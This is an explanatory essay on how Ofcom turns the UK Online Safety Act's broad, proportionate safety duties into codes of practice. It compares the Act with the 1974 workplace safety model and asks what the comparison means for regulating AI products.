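# How regulators interpret broad safety duties for AI products, and what it means for overseeing frontier AI

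## How a broad safety duty becomes something a company can follow

A broad safety duty legally requires a company to achieve safety, or to take proportionate steps towards it, without listing the steps. Legislators tend to choose such duties for products that change faster than statutes can, such as online services and artificial intelligence. A regulator usually works out what the duty means for a particular company, by publishing documents that describe acceptable conduct and choosing which companies to investigate. The fullest current example is the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, under which the communications regulator, Ofcom, oversees social media, search engines and, depending on how they work, some AI chatbots. The European Union, California and South Korea have since passed laws specifically for AI, which makes a comparison possible.

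### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what a person must do, from standards, which state an aim and leave someone to judge later whether the person met it. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive safely" is a standard. Drivers know exactly how fast they may go under a speed limit, and a camera can catch them if they exceed it, but the limit is the same on a dry, empty road at noon as it is in fog outside a school. "Drive safely" covers the fog, the school and hazards that no legislator thought of, but a driver may learn what it required only when a court rules on her crash.

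Most legal systems mix rules and standards, and often add something in between. Britain's Highway Code, for example, gives drivers detailed advice. Ignoring that advice is not in itself an offence, but a court may count it against a driver on trial for careless driving. A code of practice works similarly for a broad safety duty. A regulator writes or approves the code, which sets out measures a company can take to meet the duty. This turns part of the standard into something close to a rule, but companies can still comply in other ways.

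### The duties in the Online Safety Act

Most of the services that the UK's Online Safety Act now covers previously faced no UK regulation of user safety, according to the law firm HFW. The Act became law on 26 October 2023. According to *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, it applies to user-to-user services and search services with links to the UK, wherever the company is based. On a user-to-user service, users can encounter content that other users post or share, so the term includes forums and dating apps as well as large social networks. A search service lets users search more than one website or database.

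Section 1 sets out the purpose of the duties that follow, which "seek to secure" that services are "safe by design" and that children get a higher standard of protection than adults. Safety by design means dealing with foreseeable harm in how a product is built, before the harm occurs. Section 1 does not by itself oblige a company to do anything, but Ofcom, the courts and other readers can use it to interpret later sections that are unclear.

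The main duty on illegal content is in section 10. A user-to-user service must take proportionate measures, in its design or operation, to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content and to manage the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences. Parliament chose these offences, which include terrorism, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and drugs and weapons offences. The service must also run systems designed to minimise how long priority illegal content stays up, and must take down any illegal content swiftly once it learns of it. The duty covers algorithms, moderation, user support and staff policies. Section 10 does not specify any tool, error rate or time limit in hours.

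Under section 12, services that children are likely to use must also take proportionate measures to manage the risks to children in different age groups. They must run systems designed to keep children of any age away from the worst material, which includes pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parliament moved some way towards a rule by requiring services that allow such content to check ages by a method that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child, but the statute does not name the method.

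The key word in both sections is "proportionate". A measure is proportionate if its burden is justified, given the risk and what the company can manage. The Act points in particular to the findings of the company's latest risk assessment and to its size and capacity. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum therefore has the same legal duty as a platform with a hundred million users, but much less work to do to meet it.

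Sections 9 and 11 require the company itself to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, of the risks to them. It must keep the assessment up to date and reassess the risks before any significant change to the service's design or operation. The company therefore helps set the standard by which Ofcom will judge it, because a company that finds little risk will also conclude that only limited measures are proportionate. As a check on this, a poor assessment is itself a breach.

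### How Ofcom writes a code

Ofcom, the Office of Communications, had regulated other industries for about twenty years when the Online Safety Act gave it online safety as well. Parliament created it in 2002, and at the end of 2003 it replaced five separate regulators of television, radio, telephones and the airwaves. It still regulates all of these, along with broadband, on-demand programmes and the postal service, which it took on later. Broadcasters need a licence from Ofcom, but anyone can open a website to British users without asking permission. Ofcom therefore has to find the online companies it regulates, persuade them that the Act applies to them, and explain what it wants.

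Ofcom explains the duties mainly through its codes. Under section 41 it must write one code on terrorism, one on child sexual exploitation and abuse, and one or more on the remaining duties. The codes cannot simply restate the statute, because, as Ofcom notes in *Our approach to developing codes measures*, the Act requires the measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they entail in practice. The measures must also be proportionate and technically feasible, and Ofcom must consider whether they suit services of different kinds and sizes.

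Ofcom must then, by statute, consult the Secretary of State, who is the minister responsible; representatives of the companies, of users, of children and of people who have suffered harm; experts in human rights, public health and emerging technology; the Information Commissioner; the Children's Commissioner; and several others. Once it has settled on a draft, Ofcom submits it to the Secretary of State, who has a limited power under section 44 to send it back with directions, for instance to comply with an international obligation or for exceptional reasons of public safety or public health. The Secretary of State cannot use that power to insist that Ofcom include a particular measure.

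Next the minister lays the draft before Parliament. During the 40-day period that follows, either House can reject the draft, but neither can rewrite it. If either House rejects it, Ofcom must prepare another. Otherwise, Ofcom must issue the code, which comes into force 21 days later.

The first codes were especially important because, under section 51, each main safety duty bound companies only from the day the first code about it came into force. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, but companies did not have to meet the illegal content duties until March 2025, about seventeen months later. Ofcom published the codes for the children's duties on 24 April 2025, and companies had to comply from 25 July (Cowper-Coles and Miah, 2025, *Online Safety Act 2023*).

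Graham Smith, who writes a blog on internet law, thinks this kind of delay results from the Act's design. Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that any defensible compromise between certainty and flexibility needs safeguards on the regulator's powers, and that a scheme requiring Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years. Ofcom gave a House of Lords committee much the same defence, citing its duties to consult, gather robust evidence and respect human rights law. A legislature that wants a regulator to fill in the detail quickly would have to give up some of those safeguards.

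### What following the code is worth

Under section 49, Ofcom must treat a provider that uses all the measures in a code that are relevant to its service as complying with the duty those measures address. This guarantee is called the safe harbour, and drivers who follow the Highway Code have no equivalent. One of the main disputes about the Act is whether the safe harbour leaves companies too little reason to do more than the code recommends.

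The codes are not compulsory, but a provider that meets its duty in another way must give particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy, and Ofcom will examine how far its alternative covers all areas of the service. Under section 50, failing to follow a code does not in itself expose a company to legal proceedings, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account wherever it is relevant. In practice, a company can adopt the listed measures and be safe, or take another approach and be ready to defend it.

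Ofcom can investigate suspected breaches. Because it has limited staff and a very large number of services to oversee, it must choose which breaches and which companies to pursue first. If it finds against a company, it issues a provisional notice of contravention, and the company can respond with arguments and evidence. Ofcom may then confirm the decision and impose a fine no larger than the one it proposed in the notice.

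The maximum fine, set in Schedule 13 to the Act, is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £5 billion of qualifying revenue could face a fine of £500 million. Below £180 million of qualifying revenue, the maximum is the flat £18 million, so a tiny service could in theory face a fine many times its income, although Ofcom must keep any penalty proportionate to the failure. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) reports that Ofcom decided to count only worldwide revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services. A conglomerate that makes most of its money from cloud computing or advertising elsewhere would therefore have a lower maximum than its total revenue suggests. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their services from an offending site or block access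 to it.

### One package, from proposal to force

The most recent changes to the codes show how long each stage takes. Ofcom consulted on its *Additional Safety Measures* (2025) for sixteen weeks, from 30 June to 20 October 2025. It proposed that sites stop people from commenting on, sending gifts to or recording children's livestreams, and that they ban users who share child sexual abuse material. GRC Report's *Ofcom Tightens the Screws on Tech Over Child Safety & Illegal Content* gave summer 2026 as the date for final decisions.

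Ofcom split the package. In February 2026 it announced that it would bring forward its decision on intimate images shared without consent. MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026) reports that Ofcom confirmed on 18 May that platforms and search services should use detection technology against these images, including AI-generated deepfakes. In June Ofcom settled a measure on crisis response, which has services prepare a written protocol for sudden surges of illegal or harmful content that threaten public safety, and postponed the rest until the autumn. The crisis measure has since completed the procedure. The law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running log of the Act, gives its date of issue as 12 October and the date it came into force as 2 November, exactly the 21 days set out in the procedure.

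The bulk of the package reached the minister on 16 November 2026, nearly thirteen months after the consultation closed. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, laid it before Parliament the same day. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, describes amendments to four existing codes and one entirely new code. The four, as DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists them, are the illegal content and protection of children codes, each in a version for user-to-user services and a version for search services. (DCMS is the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.)

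The new code covers proactive technology, meaning tools that look for illegal or harmful content before anyone reports it. The established tool is hash matching, which compares content with a database of known illegal material. Under the amended codes, Ofcom recommends it more widely, for child abuse material on pornography services and for terrorist material. In the new code, Ofcom also recommends technology to detect child sexual abuse images that nobody has identified before. This is harder, because the database contains nothing to match, and more intrusive. The Act constrains when Ofcom may recommend such tools. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the recommendation applies only to large platforms and to content that users share publicly.

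Under the package, services should also ban adults who share child sexual abuse material or groom children, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they never wanted. Services should keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendation feeds while they assess it. Services that protect only some of their users from contact by strangers should use highly effective age checks to find the accounts that need protecting. Murray does not mention the livestreaming limits in his account of the package.

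Campaigners had asked for more, particularly software that scans images on a user's phone before they are encrypted. Ofcom answered that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". The Act places duties on service providers, which Ofcom interprets as excluding users' devices. For encrypted chats, its guidance lets a platform judge a whole group indirectly, by its profile picture, its description or coded terms supported by a police report. Ofcom conceded that this could interfere significantly with privacy.

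DCMS's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) described "new laws" forcing pornography sites to use the technology. On the same day, Murray, reporting to Parliament, wrote that Ofcom "recommends" it. Murray's wording is accurate, because sites remain free to protect their users by other means. Few seem likely to try, though, since they would give up the safe harbour and have to persuade Ofcom that their own method is good enough.

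The measures are not yet in force. Parliament's 40-day period from 16 November would end on Christmas Day, but it excludes any break of more than four days taken by both Houses, so the Christmas recess should push the end into January. Ofcom must then issue the codes and wait 21 days. Martin gives February 2027 as the expected date, provided Parliament does not object, which fits this timetable. The whole process will have taken about twenty months, including about three in Parliament. Ofcom plans another consultation in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to a wider range of harms.

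### Four views of the arrangement

Few people are satisfied with this system, and AI products have given them more to disagree about. Defenders of broad duties argue that the duties outlast any particular product, and that regulators who already know an industry should apply them to AI. Many campaigners accept the duties but blame the regulator. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint Civil Society Briefing Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), from children's advocates and their allies, criticises Ofcom for concentrating on content and takedown instead of requiring safer design. Another group objects that the duties are vague. Smith lists some of its complaints, including unclear scope, the removal of too much user content and a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums. Others think the argument about online safety law largely misses frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models,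 because the gravest risks from those models fall outside any existing regulator's remit and need a law of their own.

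## The view that broad duties and existing regulators work best

For half a century, Britain has relied on a broad duty to keep workplaces safe, and the people who first proposed the online duties modelled them on it. They argue that a broad duty adapts to new products without new legislation, especially if a regulator that already knows the industry enforces it. The UK government has used part of this argument in its policy on AI.

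### The law that replaced a rulebook

In 1970 the British government asked Lord Robens to lead a review of workplace safety law. According to *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022), his committee found nine main groups of statutes, nearly 500 sets of regulations under them and, in England alone, seven inspectorates. New regulations under the main Acts took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. In five out of every six accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific regulation, so an employer could obey every rule and still run a dangerous factory. In its 1972 report the committee called keeping such law up to date "an endless and increasingly hopeless task" and placed the main responsibility for safety on "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

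Robens was an awkward person to make this case. In 1966 a Coal Board waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing nearly 150 people, most of them children. The official tribunal strongly criticised both the Board and Robens. Iain McLean, a professor who later studied the official papers, called Robens's appointment to review safety law "beyond satire". Yet Aberfan is also one of the best arguments for a general duty. The Online Safety Act Network, which coordinates British campaigners on the Act, explains in its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act* that the mining safety laws of the time protected miners, so they did not cover the disaster, which hurt no miners.

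The Trades Union Congress told the committee that it did not accept the case for replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and that it wanted more inspectors and bigger fines. The committee seems to have quickly dismissed the request for inspectors and fines. After the report came out, though, the unions and the employers' confederation wrote jointly to ministers to urge them to legislate.

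Under section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of employees at work. Section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the business may affect, such as villagers living below a waste tip. Under section 6, those who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work must test it and tell customers about serious risks discovered later. Designers and manufacturers must also do the research needed to discover risks and, as far as is reasonably practicable, remove them. Section 6 therefore requires safety by design, although it excuses failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

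### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The courts had worked out what "reasonably practicable" meant before 1974, in a case about a mine. Mr Edwards died when part of an underground road collapsed on him, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the road would have been prohibitively expensive. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure. As the legal advice charity CASCAIDr explains in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

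In 1949 the Court of Appeal described how to decide whether a precaution is reasonably practicable. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and Mrs Edwards won. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator under the 1974 Act, still quotes the passage in its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".

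The word "gross" makes the test stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a guard rail costs £3 million and would prevent £2 million worth of injuries. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under the *Edwards* test the company may well have to install it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but the larger the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before a company may refuse a safety measure.

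Inspectors seldom need to do this arithmetic. They usually compare what a company does with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. A company that prefers another method must show that it works at least as well. If a new technology has no established practice, the company must follow whatever good practice does apply, consider what more it could do, and do it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

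The Online Safety Act is less strict in two ways. Its test is whether a measure is "proportionate", which, unlike "gross disproportion", is not weighted towards safety. Its safe harbour also protects a company that follows Ofcom's codes, even if it could cheaply do more about a new risk the codes do not yet address.

### Taking the duty online

In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped to create Ofcom, proposed a similar duty for social media. The Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, published their work, which they consolidated in *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019). The paper compares several British systems of regulation. Woods and Perrin doubted that the broadcasting model would suit the internet, because it involves judging individual programmes, and nobody could judge billions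 of posts that way. They preferred the model of the 1974 Act. They argued that a social network resembles a pub or an office because its owner decides how it works and should answer for whether it is safe.

Woods and Perrin's draft duty borrowed its wording from the 1974 Act. A company would have to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that users were "free from harm arising from its operation or use". The regulator would enforce this using a method taken from pollution control. It would agree with the company, its users and victims on how to measure a harm, and take a first measurement. The company would then spend money on reducing the harm, using methods of its own choice, and the regulator would measure again. If the level did not fall, or the company refused to cooperate, the company would face penalties.

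Parliament accepted the general idea and chose Ofcom as the regulator, as Woods and Perrin had recommended, but it made the law much more complicated than the proposal. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* was deliberately short, whereas the Online Safety Act has more than 200 sections. The Online Safety Act Network complains that companies must sort content into types to find out which duties apply, which draws attention to takedowns and away from design. Some of the strongest supporters of broad duties are therefore defending a model that relies more on those duties than Britain's does.

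Sir Jeremy Wright was culture secretary when the government adopted the duty of care in its 2019 white paper on online harms. On 3 November 2026 he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had faced a choice between a duty of care and a list of dos and don'ts. He said such a list goes "out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it". Woods, a witness at the same session, agreed that a principles-based approach helps to future-proof the law. Both also think that Ofcom does less with the Act than it could. Wright admitted to "a sense of parental responsibility" for the law, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but his argument can be assessed on its merits.

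### The argument, premise by premise

This view starts from the premise that products change faster than statutes. Robens's five-year average supports this, and so does the history of the online safety law. In April 2019 Woods and Perrin warned that if Britain waited three or four years, the harms might be out of control. The first duties took effect almost six years later. A duty to manage risk can cover new features without amendment, whereas a list of prohibited features drawn up in 2019 would not have mentioned chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

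A broad duty, however, applies only to the companies within its scope, and definitions of scope can also go out of date. The 1974 Act has lasted partly because it applies to employers, whatever they make. The Online Safety Act applies to particular types of service, which Parliament defined according to how services worked at the time. "Proportionate measures" may be as flexible a phrase as "reasonably practicable", but the Online Safety Act's duties don't cover a product that falls outside those definitions.

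Another premise is that companies understand their own systems better than any legislator. Woods and Perrin would leave the choice of method to "those best placed to come up with solutions in context". Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, reasoned in the same way in *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), his review of health and safety law for the government. He found no case for radical change, because the regulations rely on those who create risks to decide how to control them.

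However, a company also knows its own costs better than the regulator does, and it has a motive to exaggerate them. A company that finds a safety measure inconvenient can call it impractical, and the regulator may struggle to prove otherwise. In *Edwards*, the court required the mine owner to prove that the measure was impractical. Letting companies choose their methods is much safer when they must also justify rejecting a safety measure.

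Supporters also want whoever creates a risk to pay for preventing the harm. Woods and Perrin appeal to the economic principle that the polluter pays. A factory that can dump waste in a river for nothing will dump too much, because other people suffer the damage. Likewise, a platform that earns money from a risky feature and pays nothing for the harm has little reason to redesign it, unless it faces fines for breaching a duty. Under their proposal, though, individuals could neither complain to the regulator nor sue for a breach. Designated organisations could bring "super-complaints" on their behalf. Companies would therefore bear the cost only as far as the regulator was willing and able to enforce the duty.

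Woods and Perrin favoured having an existing regulator with experience of global companies enforce the duty, partly to avoid the delay of setting up a new one. Woods gave the Lords committee a related reason to keep the present system, saying that if Parliament began again, companies would have less incentive to comply with the current law while they waited for the new one.

### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

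Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) gives a more general account of when broad standards make sense. It explains that rules usually cost more to create, because legislators must work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the standard requires, and a court or regulator has to do so again afterwards.

The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will need the answer. In a simplified calculation, a rule is cheaper overall than a standard if the total savings from applying it exceed the extra cost of writing it. If a rule costs an extra £2 million to write and saves £500 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 4,000 uses. If the product changes after 1,000 uses and nobody needs the rule again, it will have recovered only £500,000 of that extra cost.

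This makes Wright's point more precise. Rapid change favours standards because a rule can be used fewer times before it goes out of date. But the same reasoning favours rules for questions that come up constantly and have stable answers. Thousands of services must decide whether to use hash matching to find known child abuse images, and it would be wasteful for each to work out the answer alone. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports something like the current mixture, with a broad duty for new problems and a detailed code for familiar ones.

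Kaplow adds that a law affects behaviour only if people can find out what it requires. People can look up a rule, but if advice about a standard is expensive, they are less likely to act as the standard intends. This matters most for small companies, which have less money for lawyers.

### What principles need from a regulator

Principles-based regulation relies on broad principles more than detailed rules. British financial regulators championed it in the years before the 2008 crisis. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued that its full form can be effective and durable but is vulnerable in several ways. For instance, principles give firms freedom, but firms that fear misinterpreting them may all adopt the same cautious practices. Regulators must enforce principles to make them credible, but if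 they punish firms too zealously for reasonable interpretations, firms may demand detailed rules again.

Black stresses trust more than any other condition. Principles can help build trust between a regulator and the firms it oversees, but Black thinks its core elements must already exist for the system to work well, or perhaps at all. Firms must believe the regulator will treat honest judgements fairly, and the regulator must believe firms are trying to meet the aim. She also argues that switching to detailed rules would not necessarily remove many of the problems.

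Principles-based regulation lost favour after the financial crisis, as Black (2010) traced in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*. The Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford (2010) argued in the *McGill Law Journal* that the crisis showed the danger of principles without an effective regulator behind them, and that rushing back to rules would be the wrong response.

Black's condition is hard to meet for online services. Ofcom does not license them, many operate from abroad, and some have no dealings with it until it opens an investigation. Workplace inspectors can at least visit a factory and speak to its workers, though critics think HSE does too little of this. O'Neill (2025), in *Flatlining*, an article in the workers' safety magazine *Hazards*, describes inspections and prosecutions as "in freefall", while about 18,000 workers a year still die or suffer serious injuries.

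### Fifty years of workplace deaths

Supporters of the 1974 model can point to a fall in workplace deaths. In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive turns 50* (2025). In the year to March 2026, 126 workers died, or 0.37 for every 100,000, according to HSE (2026). The true fall is larger than these figures show, because the 1974 count left out the self-employed. HSE credits itself with a "central role" in the improvement.

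Alan Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, examined how much the law contributed to the fall in fatal injuries in *What difference did Robens make?* (2022). The rate fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, an average of 4.8% a year, but fatal accidents had already been falling by 3.5% a year in the 1960s, under the old rulebook. If that trend had continued for 45 years, the rate would have fallen by about 80% anyway, to about a fifth of its 1974 level instead of an eighth. That difference would mean many lives saved, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, and nobody knows whether the old trend would have lasted.

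Similar countries improved at about the same pace as Britain. Over roughly the same decades, the annual fall was 4.4% in France, 4.2% in Japan, 4.6% in Canada and 4.7% in Poland. Spence assumes that none of them had a system quite like Britain's. Britain's economy also changed. In the late 1960s, about 150 people a year died in British mines and quarries, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Most of those mines have since closed. According to research that Spence cites, the move to less dangerous occupations explains about 60% of the fall in non-fatal injuries between 1986 and 2003.

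Some of the evidence favours the model more clearly. Non-fatal injuries rose in the 1960s, then fell by 4% a year from 1986/87, faster than in France, Spain or the United States, though not Germany. Adjusted for the mix of industries, the UK's rate of fatal injuries in 2018 was about half the EU average. Spence concludes that the 1974 system deserves part of the credit for safer workplaces, especially the fall in non-fatal injuries. That seems fair, but these figures cannot establish how much the system contributed, because there is no Britain that kept the old rules to compare with.

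He could not make such a judgement about illness. The rate of work-related stress, depression or anxiety more than doubled between 1990 and 2019/20, although people may also have become readier to report it. The accident figures also leave out diseases such as mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, which killed 2,146 people in 2024, mostly because of exposure decades earlier. Unlike an injury from a fall, illness builds up slowly and can have many causes. Much of the harm that worries online safety campaigners, such as anxiety or an eating disorder, is more like illness in this respect, so the workplace record is weakest as evidence on the kind of harm most similar to theirs.

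### The same idea in AI policy

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government applied part of this thinking to AI in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed neither a new AI regulator nor a general AI law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, communications and data protection, would apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
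- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The government argued that the technology was changing quickly, that its risks depended on how people used it, and that a medicines regulator would understand an AI diagnostic tool better than a general AI office would.

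The white paper nevertheless lacked the central feature of the 1974 Act, a legal duty on the company that creates the risk. The government addressed the five principles to regulators and chose not to give them legal force at first, although it expected to require regulators to have regard to them later. Regulators could apply the principles only through their existing powers. A company whose product no regulator clearly covered acquired no new obligation. Supporters of broad duties can reasonably say that the white paper's approach was not a full trial of their idea.

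In February 2024 the same government said that it expected developers of the most capable models to need binding requirements eventually. Labour promised such requirements in its manifesto that summer and won the election. In the King's Speech in July 2024, it said that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not published a bill, and Britain still has no statute written for frontier AI. The country's AI policy therefore still depends mainly on existing regulators, and the effect of the five principles depends on those regulators' powers and expertise, which are uneven.

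## The view that the regulator reads its duties too narrowly

Some of Ofcom's sharpest critics helped bring about the Online Safety Act. Children's charities, bereaved parents and several politicians who shaped the bill think Parliament gave Ofcom enough power and that Ofcom has misread the law. Wright told the House of Lords committee in November 2026 that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Ofcom says it is following the words Parliament chose. The two sides disagree about particular provisions, and neither has the stronger argument on every one.

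### Known risks that no code covers

Suppose a company assesses its own service and finds that adults use its disappearing messages to groom children, but Ofcom's code contains no measure on disappearing messages. The company has met its duty to assess the risk. If it also adopts every relevant measure in the code, the safe harbour in section 49 protects it even if it leaves the feature unchanged.

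In February 2025 eleven organisations objected to this in a joint briefing from 5Rights Foundation. They complained that a risk could "remain active until a measure is identified", even where the company's own assessment had confirmed the risk. Ofcom's draft children's code had 40 measures, but these did not address every risk in Ofcom's own risk register. In a Commons debate that month, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), Wright predicted that if a step is not in the code, services "probably will not do it", and that some might drop protections they already had.

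Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, answered the criticism in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Ofcom leadership* (2025), the transcript of a Lords hearing. She said Ofcom had taken its approach "because it is set out in the Act". If companies' assessments reveal a risk that the codes miss, she said, Ofcom should try to devise a new measure, but sometimes there will not be one, as with private messaging, where Parliament limited what Ofcom can require. She added that Ofcom had sent back weak risk assessments, including some from the biggest companies.

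In its draft guidance for the children's duties, Ofcom responded to the fear that companies would drop protections. It warned that abandoning an existing measure might count as a significant change and raise a service's level of risk. Woods and Walsh's *Protection of Children Consultation*, a response for the Online Safety Act Network, called this "a very welcome shift". But the warning has limited force because a significant change obliges a company only to reassess the risk, which does not take away its safe harbour. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed*, on the final illegal content code, accused Ofcom of having "broadly dismissed" the concern about dropped protections.

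Ofcom is right about the wording of section 49, which makes no exception for risks that a company knows about. Some campaigners implicitly accept this, because they have asked for the safe harbour to be removed, which only Parliament can do. But Ofcom writes the code that a company must follow to earn the safe harbour, so it could in principle add a measure under which companies deal with whatever risks they find.

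### How detailed a measure must be

Woods and Maeve Walsh, the network's director, drafted such a measure in July 2024. Under it, every service would test new features during development and then respond to the risks in its assessment, for instance by adding moderation, redesigning a feature, restricting it or, if the harm was severe enough, withdrawing it. The service would also record its decisions and develop ways to measure whether they had reduced the harm. A company could then claim the safe harbour only if it had responded to its own risks.

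The main legal obstacle is Schedule 4, which requires measures to be "sufficiently clear, and at a sufficiently detailed level" for providers to understand. Dawes takes this to mean that Parliament chose specific codes. The joint briefing calls the results "micro" measures and argues that the Act doesn't require them. Under section 236 a measure includes "any step or action" that a company takes to comply, and the draft children's code already contained a measure with no precise requirements.

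Smith, the internet law blogger, defends the demand for detail because anyone subject to regulation should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them, a principle of both the rule of law and the European Convention on Human Rights. He applies this to a complaint by Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, who told the Lords committee in September 2026 that the children's code "felt like it was a technical document written for the companies", when it should have told every child how Ofcom would try to keep them safe. Smith replies that a code exists to tell platforms what they must do, as Schedule 4 makes plain.

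He is right about what a code is for, and Ofcom could explain itself to children in a separate publication. But Schedule 4 does not answer de Souza's other complaint. She said that Ofcom had focused too much on harmful content and too little on the risks that platforms create through their design (Howse, 2026, *UK's Ofcom faces info demand; Children's Commissioner criticizes impact of OSA*).

Ofcom's practice suggests that Schedule 4 gives it more discretion than Dawes implied. For age checks, Ofcom specifies a result and criteria such as accuracy and reliability, but lets companies choose the method. Dawes told the committee that pornography sites had adopted the checks more widely than Ofcom expected partly because "we have not been too prescriptive". In 2025 Ofcom also proposed that companies judge for themselves whether a detection tool was accurate enough to use.

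The measure Woods and Walsh drafted is looser than either of these. A company told to redesign risky features "where appropriate" would struggle to know when it had done enough. The parts about testing, keeping records and measuring results are much easier to follow, and Ofcom could probably add them without breaching Schedule 4. Companies would still have less certainty than they have now, because Ofcom would have to judge whether their response to a risk was good enough.

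### What counts as proportionate

Under section 13, a company's size and capacity are relevant to what is proportionate for protecting children, but so are the findings of its risk assessment, including the "nature, and severity" of the potential harm. The section introduces these factors with the words "in particular", so others can count too.

Wright reads this as ruling out measures that would be ruinously expensive, especially for a small service, and would make children only slightly safer, but says a costly measure that greatly reduced a serious risk "might well be justified". The joint briefing accuses Ofcom of a "primarily economic" approach that spares companies expense without weighing the harm to victims, the infringement of their rights or the cost to the police, courts and support services. It argues that the codes therefore left out some measures that parts of the industry already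 used, such as proactive moderation.

Ofcom answers that it can recommend only measures it has assessed and found proportionate, so it cannot tell companies to mitigate every risk they identify. Its reasoning is not always based on cost. Dawes said that Ofcom had considered banning under-18s from livestreaming but had instead proposed limits on the features that groomers rely on.

The statute clearly supports the campaigners' view that the severity of harm must count. It probably also allows Ofcom to count costs to the police and courts. But Parliament did not say how much weight each factor should have, so Ofcom could consider everything on the campaigners' list and still lawfully decide against a measure.

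Combining proportionality with the safe harbour creates a further problem. A company's duty depends on its own risks, but Ofcom has to write measures for whole classes of service. Imagine that a moderation tool costs £2 million a year and that 100 large services have group chats. The tool would prevent a great deal of abuse on five of them and almost none on the other 95. Recommending it to all 100 would cost £200 million a year, mostly wasted, so Ofcom might reasonably leave it out of the code. The five dangerous services could then follow the code without using the tool, even though spending £2 million on it would be proportionate for each of them.

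Ofcom can avoid this by recommending a measure only to services whose providers find a high risk of a particular harm, as it already does for some measures. That works if companies assess themselves honestly, but a company that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to find a lower risk.

### How much evidence a measure needs, and who holds it

Wright also objects that Ofcom treats a measure as proportionate only if substantial evidence shows that it works, a requirement for which he can find no support in the Act. Such evidence exists only for measures that somebody has already used for some time. If the codes contain only these measures, they fix the standard at current best practice, and the safe harbour gives companies little reason to try anything better.

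Dawes rejects part of this. She told the Lords committee that Ofcom's measures against grooming were "not at all standard across the industry" and were a big shift even for the largest platforms. But she also gave an example of how high the bar is. Large language models have made tools for detecting harmful content much more effective, and she said that a couple of years earlier Ofcom could not have shown such tools to be effective and proportionate. This delay could be serious for a new product such as a chatbot, which people may use for a year or more before anyone has good evidence on how to make it safer.

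The companies hold much of the relevant evidence, including which features they have tested and what happened to users. Ofcom gained the power to demand such information in January 2024, but Woods and Walsh were surprised that it had not used that power by the time it published its draft children's code that May. They noted that Ofcom often gave a lack of evidence as its reason for leaving measures out. Ofcom explained that the power had only recently come into force. In October 2025 Mark Bunting, who directs its online safety strategy, told the Lords committee that Ofcom still had little information about how accurate companies' detection tools were.

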